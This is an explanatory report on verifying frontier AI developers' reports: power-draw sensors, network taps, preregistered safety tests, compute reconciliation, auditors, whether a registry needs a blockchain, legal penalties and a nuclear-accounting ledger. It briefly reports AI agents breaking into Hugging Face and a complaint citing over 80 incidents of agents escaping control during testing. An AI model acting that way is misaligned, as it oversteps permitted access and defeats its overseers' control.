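Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, still considers the technical tools not ready for use in a December 2026 overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*.

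There has been some progress in using sensors to detect training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the electric current flowing into an AI chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current drawn while the chip was idle or answering queries, then tested whether it could detect training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with ordinary queries, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

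The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each of Birch's 25,000 chips produced false alarms that often, there would be about 2,800 an hour. An inspector would have to combine readings from many chips before accusing anyone. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If Birch secretly trained a model while the inspector was making that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training.

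Network taps fit particularly well with a ledger. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement in which the data centre's owner keeps the evidence and the verifier receives only signed hashes. The verifier can later pick random samples for examination in a secure environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed format.

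In an AI registry, each tap could file one hash a day. Those entries would be stronger evidence than Birch's own commitments, because Birch wouldn't have calculated them. They would still cover only the data centres that have taps.

### Registering a test before running it

Cheaper methods can handle Cedar's ten tests. The registry could accept safety-test reports only for tests announced beforehand. For the test on 20 March 2027, the evaluator might register a week earlier by filing hashes of Cedar-5, the questions and the marking rules. The registration would specify one run, one attempt per question and a result due by 3 April. The registry would give the test a number, such as 31. If no result arrived by the deadline, anyone reading the ledger could see that test 31 was still open.

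Cedar might rehearse the test in private first. If the ten results differ only by luck, rehearsing doesn't help, because the registered test is a fresh attempt with the same chances. But Cedar could use rehearsals to find the most favourable settings or to train the model on the questions. The evaluator should therefore keep the questions secret until the test and choose some of the settings itself, including any random numbers that affect the answers.

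Registering every test in advance would add 60 entries a year to the registry's 216. A company could use salted commitments to hide the contents of its registrations from rivals, as long as the number of registrations and the deadline remained visible.

Consecutive numbers also work for compute reports. Each developer must file 26 a year, and if Birch's report 14 follows report 12, everyone can see that report 13 is missing. Numbering can't reveal a run that Birch leaves out of all 26. A signed statement at the end of every report that the developer had no other large runs in that period would help. Leaving out Birch-8 would then make the statement false, and a false statement is easier to punish in court than an omission.

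In medicine, registering a trial hasn't ensured that its results are reported. A US law passed in 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and to report most results within a year of completing the main measurements. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had reported results for 64% of the 4,209 trials that were due, but had met the deadline for only 41%. Goldacre and colleagues had found in 2018 that results were available for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials due on the European register. Companies had reported 68% of theirs, but universities and other non-commercial sponsors only 11%.

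If evaluators and developers did no better than the American sponsors, about 35 of the 60 annual safety tests would miss their deadline. The European figures suggest that university evaluators might miss deadlines most often, perhaps because they have fewer staff for paperwork. But an AI registry would be much smaller, so one official could telephone everyone with an overdue result.

Trial sponsors can also register one outcome and publish another. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials and found that only 147 had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended. In 31% of those, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Somebody therefore has to compare each result with its registration. For AI tests, a program could do much of this by matching hashes.

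There is some evidence that registration changes what people report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials, funded by the US government, of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 57% reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered, only 8% did. Other things also changed over those decades, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

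Hiding a drug trial is also harder than hiding an AI test. A trial needs hospitals and hundreds of patients, while Cedar can ask its model 40 questions in a few minutes. Registration will probably work best for tests by outside evaluators, who know what they have run. For Cedar's internal tests, the registry would have to depend on logs, audits and employees.

### Reconciling the accounts

The chips themselves offer the best chance of finding a training run that nobody reported. They are expensive, a few companies make nearly all of them, and somebody keeps a record of each sale or rental. Suppose Birch owns 40,000 chips and rents another 20,000 from a cloud provider. An auditor could draw up this account for the first two weeks of March 2027:

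| Item | Million chip-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Birch owns | 13.44 | Chip maker's deliveries |
| Chips that Birch rents | 6.72 | Cloud provider's bills |
| **Available** | **20.16** | |
| Training Birch-7 | 8.40 | Birch's compute report |
| Serving customers | 6.00 | Birch's workload log |
| Experiments and tests | 3.00 | Birch's workload log |
| Idle or under repair | 1.50 | Birch's workload log |
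| **Unexplained** | **1.26** | |

The unexplained part is about 6% of the total, close to the error that Dean and Larsen consider achievable. At 40% of the chips' top speed, it comes to 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations per fortnight. At that rate, a secret run could cross the European threshold in twelve weeks, though it would take more than two years to reach the Californian one. A developer with ten times as many chips could reach the Californian threshold in twelve weeks with the same 6% share.

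Birch could also hide a run inside one of the other items, such as by exaggerating how much computing its customers use. The auditor should compare that figure with what customers paid. A chip maker's records show who bought the chips, not who is using them now, so they may not show that Birch lent some to another company or bought more through a subsidiary.

Developers could try to avoid reporting a large run by splitting it into several small ones, perhaps with different cloud providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist explore how this might work and derive a way to detect it under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. If the pieces were spread among several providers, each would see only its own part of the run, so a shared registry would help.

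Outsiders can't yet draw up such an account for a real company. The documents Anthropic filed for a share listing in October 2026 gave the first largely audited look into its finances. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the documents don't state how much Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually. A regulator would need the bills, and it would make sense to get them from the cloud providers as well as the developer.

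A developer's accounts would still omit computing it obtains indirectly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside company that uses AI to generate and grade training data for a developer. The chip-hours would appear in that company's accounts, and Birch's would balance without them. The group suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data, but an auditor would then have to check that promise too.

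### Filers who can contradict a developer

A seventh developer in the registry would add 36 entries a year about its own models. Those entries couldn't expose a false report by Birch, because the new developer would know hardly anything about Birch's training. A cloud provider could expose one by filing Birch's chip-hours. The choice of which other parties may file therefore matters more for truth and completeness than the choice of which developers may validate.

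| Filer | What it could file | What it could contradict | Why it might stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Deliveries to each developer | The number of chips | The developers are its customers |
| Cloud provider | Chip-hours rented | A low total or a missing run | It may be an investor or a partner |
| Outside evaluator | Registrations and results | A selected test result | It needs access to the next model |
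| Auditor | Findings about the workload log | A false allocation | The developer pays it |
| Employee | Internal evidence | Any of these | It could cost them their job |

None of these filers needs to be a validator, and their entries wouldn't overrule Birch's. If the cloud provider reports 6.72 million chip-hours and Birch accounts for 5 million, the registry would hold both figures, and the regulator would ask about a gap it couldn't have seen from Birch's figure alone. The explanation may be innocent, such as a difference in how the two companies count repairs.

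The contradiction is useful only if the filers are independent. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. Google also trains its own frontier models. A provider in that position might want to expose a rival or to protect a large customer. Legally requiring providers to file every rental above a certain size would be safer than relying on their motives.

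Evaluators depend on developers in more practical ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the evaluation organisation METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit, which went from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the analysis used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI paid for.

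METR still published a thorough and unflattering report, so such dependence doesn't have to corrupt an investigation. But a developer that disliked the questions could have slowed the work without formally refusing anything. Stan also reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. A registry could accept the state's list instead of judging evaluators itself.

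*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for independent auditors. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, as in American financial auditing. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business from this plan, but most of the safeguards would restrict those organisations.

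Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. An auditor's signature in the registry should therefore be accompanied by the audit's level, or readers may take it for a guarantee that Birch isn't hiding anything. The signature should also have an expiry date, since an audit can become misleading within days if the system changes.

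Who should pay the auditors is unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. One option is to divide the cost among the six developers, as New York does for its disclosure statements, and let a regulator assign the auditors.

The auditors' right to file may matter as much as the money. If the auditors due by the end of December 2026 under the White House accord could file a signed conclusion in a shared registry, with only a cryptographic commitment to the confidential details, a company's board couldn't suppress the conclusion.

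Companies may not act on a published finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of those findings (86%), there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the share left unaddressed is probably lower. To find out, a registry could give Cedar 60 days to file a response to the evaluator's report, under the same number as the test.

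## Do few, known and legally accountable parties need a blockchain?

If auditors, cloud providers and evaluators must check whether reports are true, the ledger only has to preserve the reports as filed. Either a single operator with witnesses or a group of validators can do that. Wüst and Gervais drew a flow chart for deciding whether a project needs a blockchain. An AI registry is a useful test of the chart because, unlike Bitcoin, which serves strangers, it has few members, who know each other and can go to court.

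### Six questions

The flow chart consists of six questions.

| Question | Answer for the AI registry |
|---|---|
| Do you need to store data? | Yes, 216 reports a year |
| Are there multiple writers? | Six if the developers validate entries, one if a regulator keeps a log |
| Can you use a trusted third party that is always online? | Only if every party accepts the same one |
| Are all writers known? | Yes |
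| Are all writers trusted? | No |
| Must the public be able to verify the ledger? | The hashes, probably, but not the full reports |

The project shouldn't use a blockchain if the answer to either of the first two questions is "no" or the answer to the third is "yes". Otherwise, it should use a permissionless blockchain if the writers are unknown. Known writers who trust each other can share a database, and known writers who don't should use a permissioned blockchain, which may or may not be open to public readers. The registry would need a permissionless blockchain only if it invited strangers to validate.

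The second question is easy to misread, because a "writer" in this procedure is a validator. Someone who counts the six developers as writers because they submit reports will answer "yes" and may build a blockchain for them, even though the registry's designers are still trying to determine whether the developers should validate. Wüst and Gervais depart from their own definition when they discuss supply chains, where they count every company with a share in the product as a writer. They also state that a central database can have no untrusted writers. That makes sense for validators, but a central database can accept reports from people its operator doesn't trust, as tax offices do with filings.

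The answer therefore depends on the third question. The requirement to be always online is easy to meet, since a registry that gets an entry every 41 hours could be down for an afternoon without much harm. Wüst and Gervais give the example of a central bank that all banks trust but that may not want to check every payment, so it could license the banks and let them validate payments among themselves. An AI regulator would not have this reason to delegate, because one official could check the form of all 216 reports in a few days.

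It is harder to say whether everyone would trust the operator, but they would have to trust it with less than the flow chart assumes. Wüst and Gervais write that users of a centralised system may each see a different version of the data and have to believe the operator. This is true of an ordinary database, but the flow chart leaves out logs that witnesses countersign. The operator can't secretly rewrite such a log, and the parties only have to trust the operator to accept valid reports, keep secrets and stay in business.

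David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, objects to this gap in *Do you need a Blockchain? Probably less than Wüst and Gervais think you do*. He argues that most businesses interested in blockchains only want an append-only ledger, which existed decades before blockchains, and that in practice a trusted party nearly always exists.

His best example, which he credits to a Reddit user, is the source code of the Linux operating system. The project has to store data, anyone may propose a change, many contributors are unknown, and programmers shouldn't need a constant connection to a central server, so according to the flow chart, Linux needs a permissionless blockchain. Its programmers instead use Git, which links the project's history with hashes but has no consensus mechanism. Linus Torvalds and the people he has authorised decide what enters the official version. The Reddit user concedes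 that "writer" might mean only these people, which would change the result, but says that this isn't obvious.

Gerard goes too far when he writes that basically nobody will ever need a permissioned blockchain. A reader commenting on his post points out that whoever hosts a Git project could send each programmer a different version. Linux programmers have little reason to fear this, but an evaluator that files a damaging report with a government might have reason to. Companies in one country can also find a party they all trust more easily than companies in several countries can.

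Wüst and Gervais are sceptical about using blockchains in supply chains. They report that Skuchain, which sells blockchain products for this purpose, admitted to them that a single trusted source of data would be enough for most features. They also point out that somebody has to record that goods have arrived at a warehouse. If the companies don't trust that person, the ledger may be full of false data, and if they do, they can share a database. Compute reports have the same problem, since each developer counts its own operations. But this argument overlooks that a developer's interests can change after it reports. Birch might report an honest figure in March 2027 and want a different one in 2029, when somebody sues it. A registry can guard against that even if it can't check the original figure.

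### Few parties

Six developers can settle many disagreements by talking. If Elm's copy of the registry contains 215 reports and everyone else's contains 216, another developer can call Elm to resolve the difference. Bitcoin's miners don't know whom to contact about a discrepancy, so they need an automatic rule for choosing between versions of the ledger. The six developers can also change the registry's format by amending a contract.

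But a small group can also keep a conspiracy secret more easily. Three developers can block a report in a consortium of six, while it would take 21 in a consortium of 60 with the equivalent rule. If each conspirator had a 5% chance of exposing the plot in a given year, three would have an 86% chance of keeping it secret for that year, and 21 would have a 34% chance.

There are fewer than 60 frontier developers, so a registry would have to recruit other participants from outside the industry. These outsiders wouldn't need votes. A university or newspaper that downloaded the registry's hashes every evening would make it riskier to rewrite records secretly, and the registry could still work without it.

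A small group also has difficulty punishing a member by excluding it. If the registry suspended Elm for misconduct, readers would lose a sixth of the reports and Elm would no longer have to file any. The registry would have to keep Elm as a filer and punish it in some other way. A public blockchain with hundreds of thousands of validators can expel one without noticeable effect.

### Known parties

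A registry with known members doesn't need mining or stakes to stop one party from posing as many. Its operators still have to decide which legal person each member is. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it named two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and added "Does 1–100", placeholders for defendants it might identify later.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) deals with part of this by defining an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. The law uses this definition to combine a company's revenue with that of its affiliates. A registry could also use it to decide who must file, but some arrangements would fall outside the definition.

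| Who does the work | Affiliate of Birch? | Who should file |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary that Birch owns entirely | Yes | Birch, for the whole group |
| A joint venture that Birch and Cedar own equally | Unclear, if neither controls it | The venture, naming both owners |
| A contractor that fine-tunes Birch-7 | No | Birch, including the contractor's computing |
| A cloud provider that owns 15% of Birch | Probably not | Both, as a check on each other |
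| A customer that trains Birch-7 further on its own | No | The customer, if it passes a threshold |

Birch could exploit these boundaries without creating any fake identities. For example, a subsidiary could do the first 6 × 10²⁵ operations of a training run, and an outside contractor could do another 6 × 10²⁵ on the same model. Each would stay below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although the model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The registry should therefore add up compute by model, as the running total in Birch's compute report does, and make one company responsible for the total.

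New York's disclosure statements list the major owners of large developers, so a registry could use them to group related companies. It couldn't use them to find contractors, which would have to appear in the compute report itself. Someone would need the authority to decide which companies and contractors belong to which developer, but this doesn't require a consensus protocol.

### Accountable parties

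Bitcoin has to prevent people from spending the same coins twice because it has no way to punish them afterwards. By the time anyone compares two conflicting histories, the thief may be gone and may never be identified. But if Elm signs a false report or two versions of the same report, the signatures will still be evidence years later, and Elm will probably still have offices and bank accounts that a court can reach.

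Because the parties are few, known and legally accountable, punishment after the fact can realistically replace some of what consensus does. If a log's operator signs two conflicting versions, its signatures prove it, and a court can order it to restore the right one. Readers may have relied on the wrong version for a few days before then, which would be a disaster in a payment system but rarely in an archive of test reports. Consensus would have prevented the conflicting versions, but it wouldn't have caught a false figure in either.

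The registry's rules should state in advance who is responsible for a signature. Otherwise, Elm could say that a junior employee signed without permission or that somebody stole its key. A simple rule would make each company responsible for everything signed with its registered key until it reports the key stolen.

The expected penalty for lying also has to exceed the gain. Suppose Cedar expects to make an extra $50 million by releasing Cedar-5 with a flattering test result. If Cedar were certain it would be caught, a penalty slightly above $50 million would deter it. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. Only a legislature can increase the fine, though a ledger can make a lie more likely to be proved.

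### What a false report costs

American lawmakers have set much lower penalties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties for violating SB 53 according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. Amendments had reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes an even larger cut in New York, where the legislature had passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

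| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| Missing disclosure statement | No such duty | Up to $1,000 a day |
| Who can sue over violations | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private lawsuits |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the starting date for New York's RAISE Act and reports that Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. As of December 2026, the Act doesn't apply yet, so nobody has had to pay a fine under it.

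A maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large", or about 18 hours of revenue. Birch's training run costs about $1.2 million a day. Even if all 26 of its compute reports in a year were false and each counted as a separate violation, the fines would add only 6% to the cost of training. A company that never filed its New York disclosure statement could owe $365,000 after a year.

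A false registry entry might not be a violation. California's penalties cover large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, break their own safety framework, or make false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they are following that framework. A false result on Cedar's pathogen questions might qualify. Birch's count of operations probably wouldn't, since SB 53 doesn't require one. According to the Assembly's analysis, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so Cedar could argue that it believed its report. A hash of the test transcripts, filed on the same day, would make that argument easier to check.

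The penalty section also applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report, but it wouldn't face these fines for failing to publish one.

New York has more room to change this. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The department might be able to require compute reports without a new law, and the Act's penalties might then apply to false ones. But the Act lets a large developer argue that some other person or factor caused the harm. It also lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to expose a false report.

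### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also use older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

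The case, which the court has not yet decided, partly concerns missing reports. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Attorney General also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports.

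OpenAI may have had no duty to report many of the other incidents. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. A registry with a broader duty could have changed the dispute. If every developer had to sign a statement each fortnight listing all losses of control and confirming that there were no others, a company that listed 27 while knowing of 80 would have signed a false statement, which is easier to prove than a misleading impression. If the company had also filed a daily hash of its internal logs, the state could check whether the records it subpoenaed were the originals.

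OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, so no filing rule would have made it report the attack while it was happening. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so victims should be able to file too.

The possible penalties are much harder to predict than SB 53's. Xinhua reports that California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe up to about $265,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe up to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants the court to order changes to how the company works. Those changes could cost a frontier developer far more than the fines.

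This kind of accountability is slow. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A judgment could take years. That delay is acceptable for punishing a false report from 2027, provided that the registry's records survive. But a lawsuit can't undo the release of a dangerous model that officials allowed because they believed the report.

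Enforcement also depends on one official's priorities. In September, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group argues that this may have violated SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue under that law, so the group can publish its evidence but couldn't take it to court even with a better ledger.

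### Promises without penalties

Many of the commitments a registry might record are voluntary, including those in the White House accord. The administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier models, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused to report one.

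The case against OpenAI suggests that voluntary statements can have legal consequences, since Bonta treats the company's public assurances about safety as deceptive. But this gives every developer's lawyers a reason to make future promises vaguer. If the registry were voluntary, they might advise the company to file as few exact figures as possible. A legal duty to fill in particular fields would remove that option.

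### Developers under different governments

Accountability is even weaker when the parties answer to different governments. A California court can order a local company to correct a report or pay a fine, but it has much less power over a foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States. That developer may also have good reason to doubt that an American regulator would treat its reports fairly.

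Even close allies can disagree about who should see a test. Britain's AI Security Institute often tests frontier models before their release, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

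The administration soon reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried by The Straits Times. The dispute lasted less than three weeks, but it shows how a registry could fail without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Suppose the British institute had registered a test of Cedar-5 with a result due by 3 April. Readers would see the deadline pass with the test still open, but they couldn't tell whether Cedar had refused, the institute had been too busy or a government had intervened. There would also be nobody to sue, because the White House had only made a request.

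The registry could require a signed explanation for every missed deadline. Cedar might write that it was waiting for permission from a government, or the institute could file its own account. But if the registry's only operator were American, the same government could ask it to leave that account out. A witness outside the United States would notice if the operator later removed the entry, but not if the operator never accepted it.

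Companies may also distrust their own government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government with that much influence over sales could punish a developer for filing an inconvenient report without giving that as the reason. It could also use confidential compute reports to help a favoured company. And if a federal agency ran the log and lost a report, federal prosecutors might be slow to act against it.

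American state and federal governments can act independently, as when California sued OpenAI while the White House was relying on pledges. A registry with one log in a federal agency and another in a state agency would therefore be a little harder for either government to control, although both agencies would still be American.

### States instead of companies

Governments that don't trust each other fit the flow chart's description of a permissioned blockchain better than companies do. The governments are few and known, but they usually can't force each other into court. If no state accepts another's regulator as the operator, and no international body is available, the answer to the third question is no. National regulators could then validate the entries, while developers would only file them. This would also avoid the antitrust problems of a ledger run by competitors, and the validators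 would have no products to protect.

But a state might want to block a report that embarrassed its leading developer or revealed how much computing its military used. Allies might vote together, so counting states would overstate how independent they were. If a ledger had seven member states and required five signatures per entry, three allies could block any entry. The members might therefore require signatures from at least two rival blocs, which would give each bloc a veto.

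The states could avoid these votes by each keeping its own log and countersigning everyone else's. Birch would file in the United States, and the American regulator would send its latest tree head to the British, European and Japanese regulators every evening. The British institute could record in its own log that it had been waiting for Cedar-5 since March, without asking the American regulator. Readers would have to check four logs instead of one, but none of the four governments could secretly rewrite its own or keep an entry out of the other three.

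Separate logs work because the reports hardly depend on each other. Alder's report on its March training is valid whether it comes before or after Birch's. That would change if a treaty limited the world's total computing. Suppose the limit were 10²⁸ operations a year, with 5 × 10²⁶ left in December. If the American log approved a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations for Alder while the European log approved one of the same size for a developer in France, each run would fit within the limit, but together they would exceed it. This is the double-spending problem with computing instead of coins. To prevent it, the states would need to agree on one order of entries before either run began, and a consensus protocol would be one way to do that.

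An international agency could also keep the record. In nuclear arms control, rival states have long reported their nuclear material to an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and let its inspectors check those reports. If states created a similar agency for AI and trusted it with the record, Wüst and Gervais would advise them not to use a blockchain.

### A ledger for nuclear material

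The closest trial of a shared registry for sensitive reports comes from nuclear accounting. In March 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, launched SLAFKA, a prototype it had built with an American think tank and the University of New South Wales. Finnish operators must report every change in their nuclear material to STUK and the European Commission, and STUK also sends declarations to the IAEA. The three authorities kept separate databases and didn't compare the balances, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. Finland was also building a repository for spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, where inspectors can't go back to count the fuel. The repository's records must stay reliable for at least the century it operates.

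SLAFKA had six fictional members: two power companies, the repository, and a national, a regional and an international regulator. They used Hyperledger Fabric, the platform for permissioned ledgers. When one power company shipped a batch of fuel to the repository, the ledger handled it in steps:

1. The sender entered the shipment, and the ledger marked the batch as in transit.
2. The repository could see that the batch was coming but couldn't change its record.
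3. On arrival, the repository confirmed receipt and entered the new location. If its measurements differed from the sender's, it had to enter them separately, so that the difference stayed visible.
4. The ledger marked the batch as unverified, as it did after every change.
5. A regulator inspected the batch and marked it as verified. Operators couldn't do this.

Operators could see only their own material and incoming shipments. The national and regional regulators could see everything, and the international regulator could see slightly less detail about locations.

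The prototype worked as a reporting system. It stored and displayed the records that the rules required and exported them in formats that existing software could read. Its developers expected it to let inspectors see changes as operators entered them, instead of 30 to 60 days later. Operators had been using the monthly reporting schedule to check their figures before submitting them, so immediate access raised the question of when a working entry becomes an official report. An AI registry would face the same question. One suggestion was for each company to keep a private ledger of daily movements and post only reconciled figures to the shared one.

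SLAFKA shows very little about consensus, because the computer that proposed a transaction was the only one that affirmed its validity. In theory, an operator could have approved its own invalid entry. The developers left out rules for approval by several members because they didn't know what such rules should look like for nuclear material. They also didn't try to provide the security that real nuclear records would need. SLAFKA was therefore mostly a shared database with a tamper-evident history and a regulator whom everyone accepted.

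Two of its features would still be useful for AI. Cedar-5 could lose its "tested" mark automatically whenever Cedar filed a new version of the weights, and only an outside evaluator could restore it. Matching shipments with receipts would suit chip deliveries and cloud rentals, where two companies know about each transaction. It wouldn't suit a training run in Birch's own data centre, which has no second party to confirm it.

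SLAFKA doesn't appear to have gone into official use. Finland couldn't have adopted it alone, because Finnish operators also report under the rules of Euratom, the European nuclear community. The pandemic kept the team from presenting the prototype to Euratom's officials in person. An AI registry would have less trouble fitting in with existing reporting systems if its founders acted soon, because no international system for reporting training runs exists yet.
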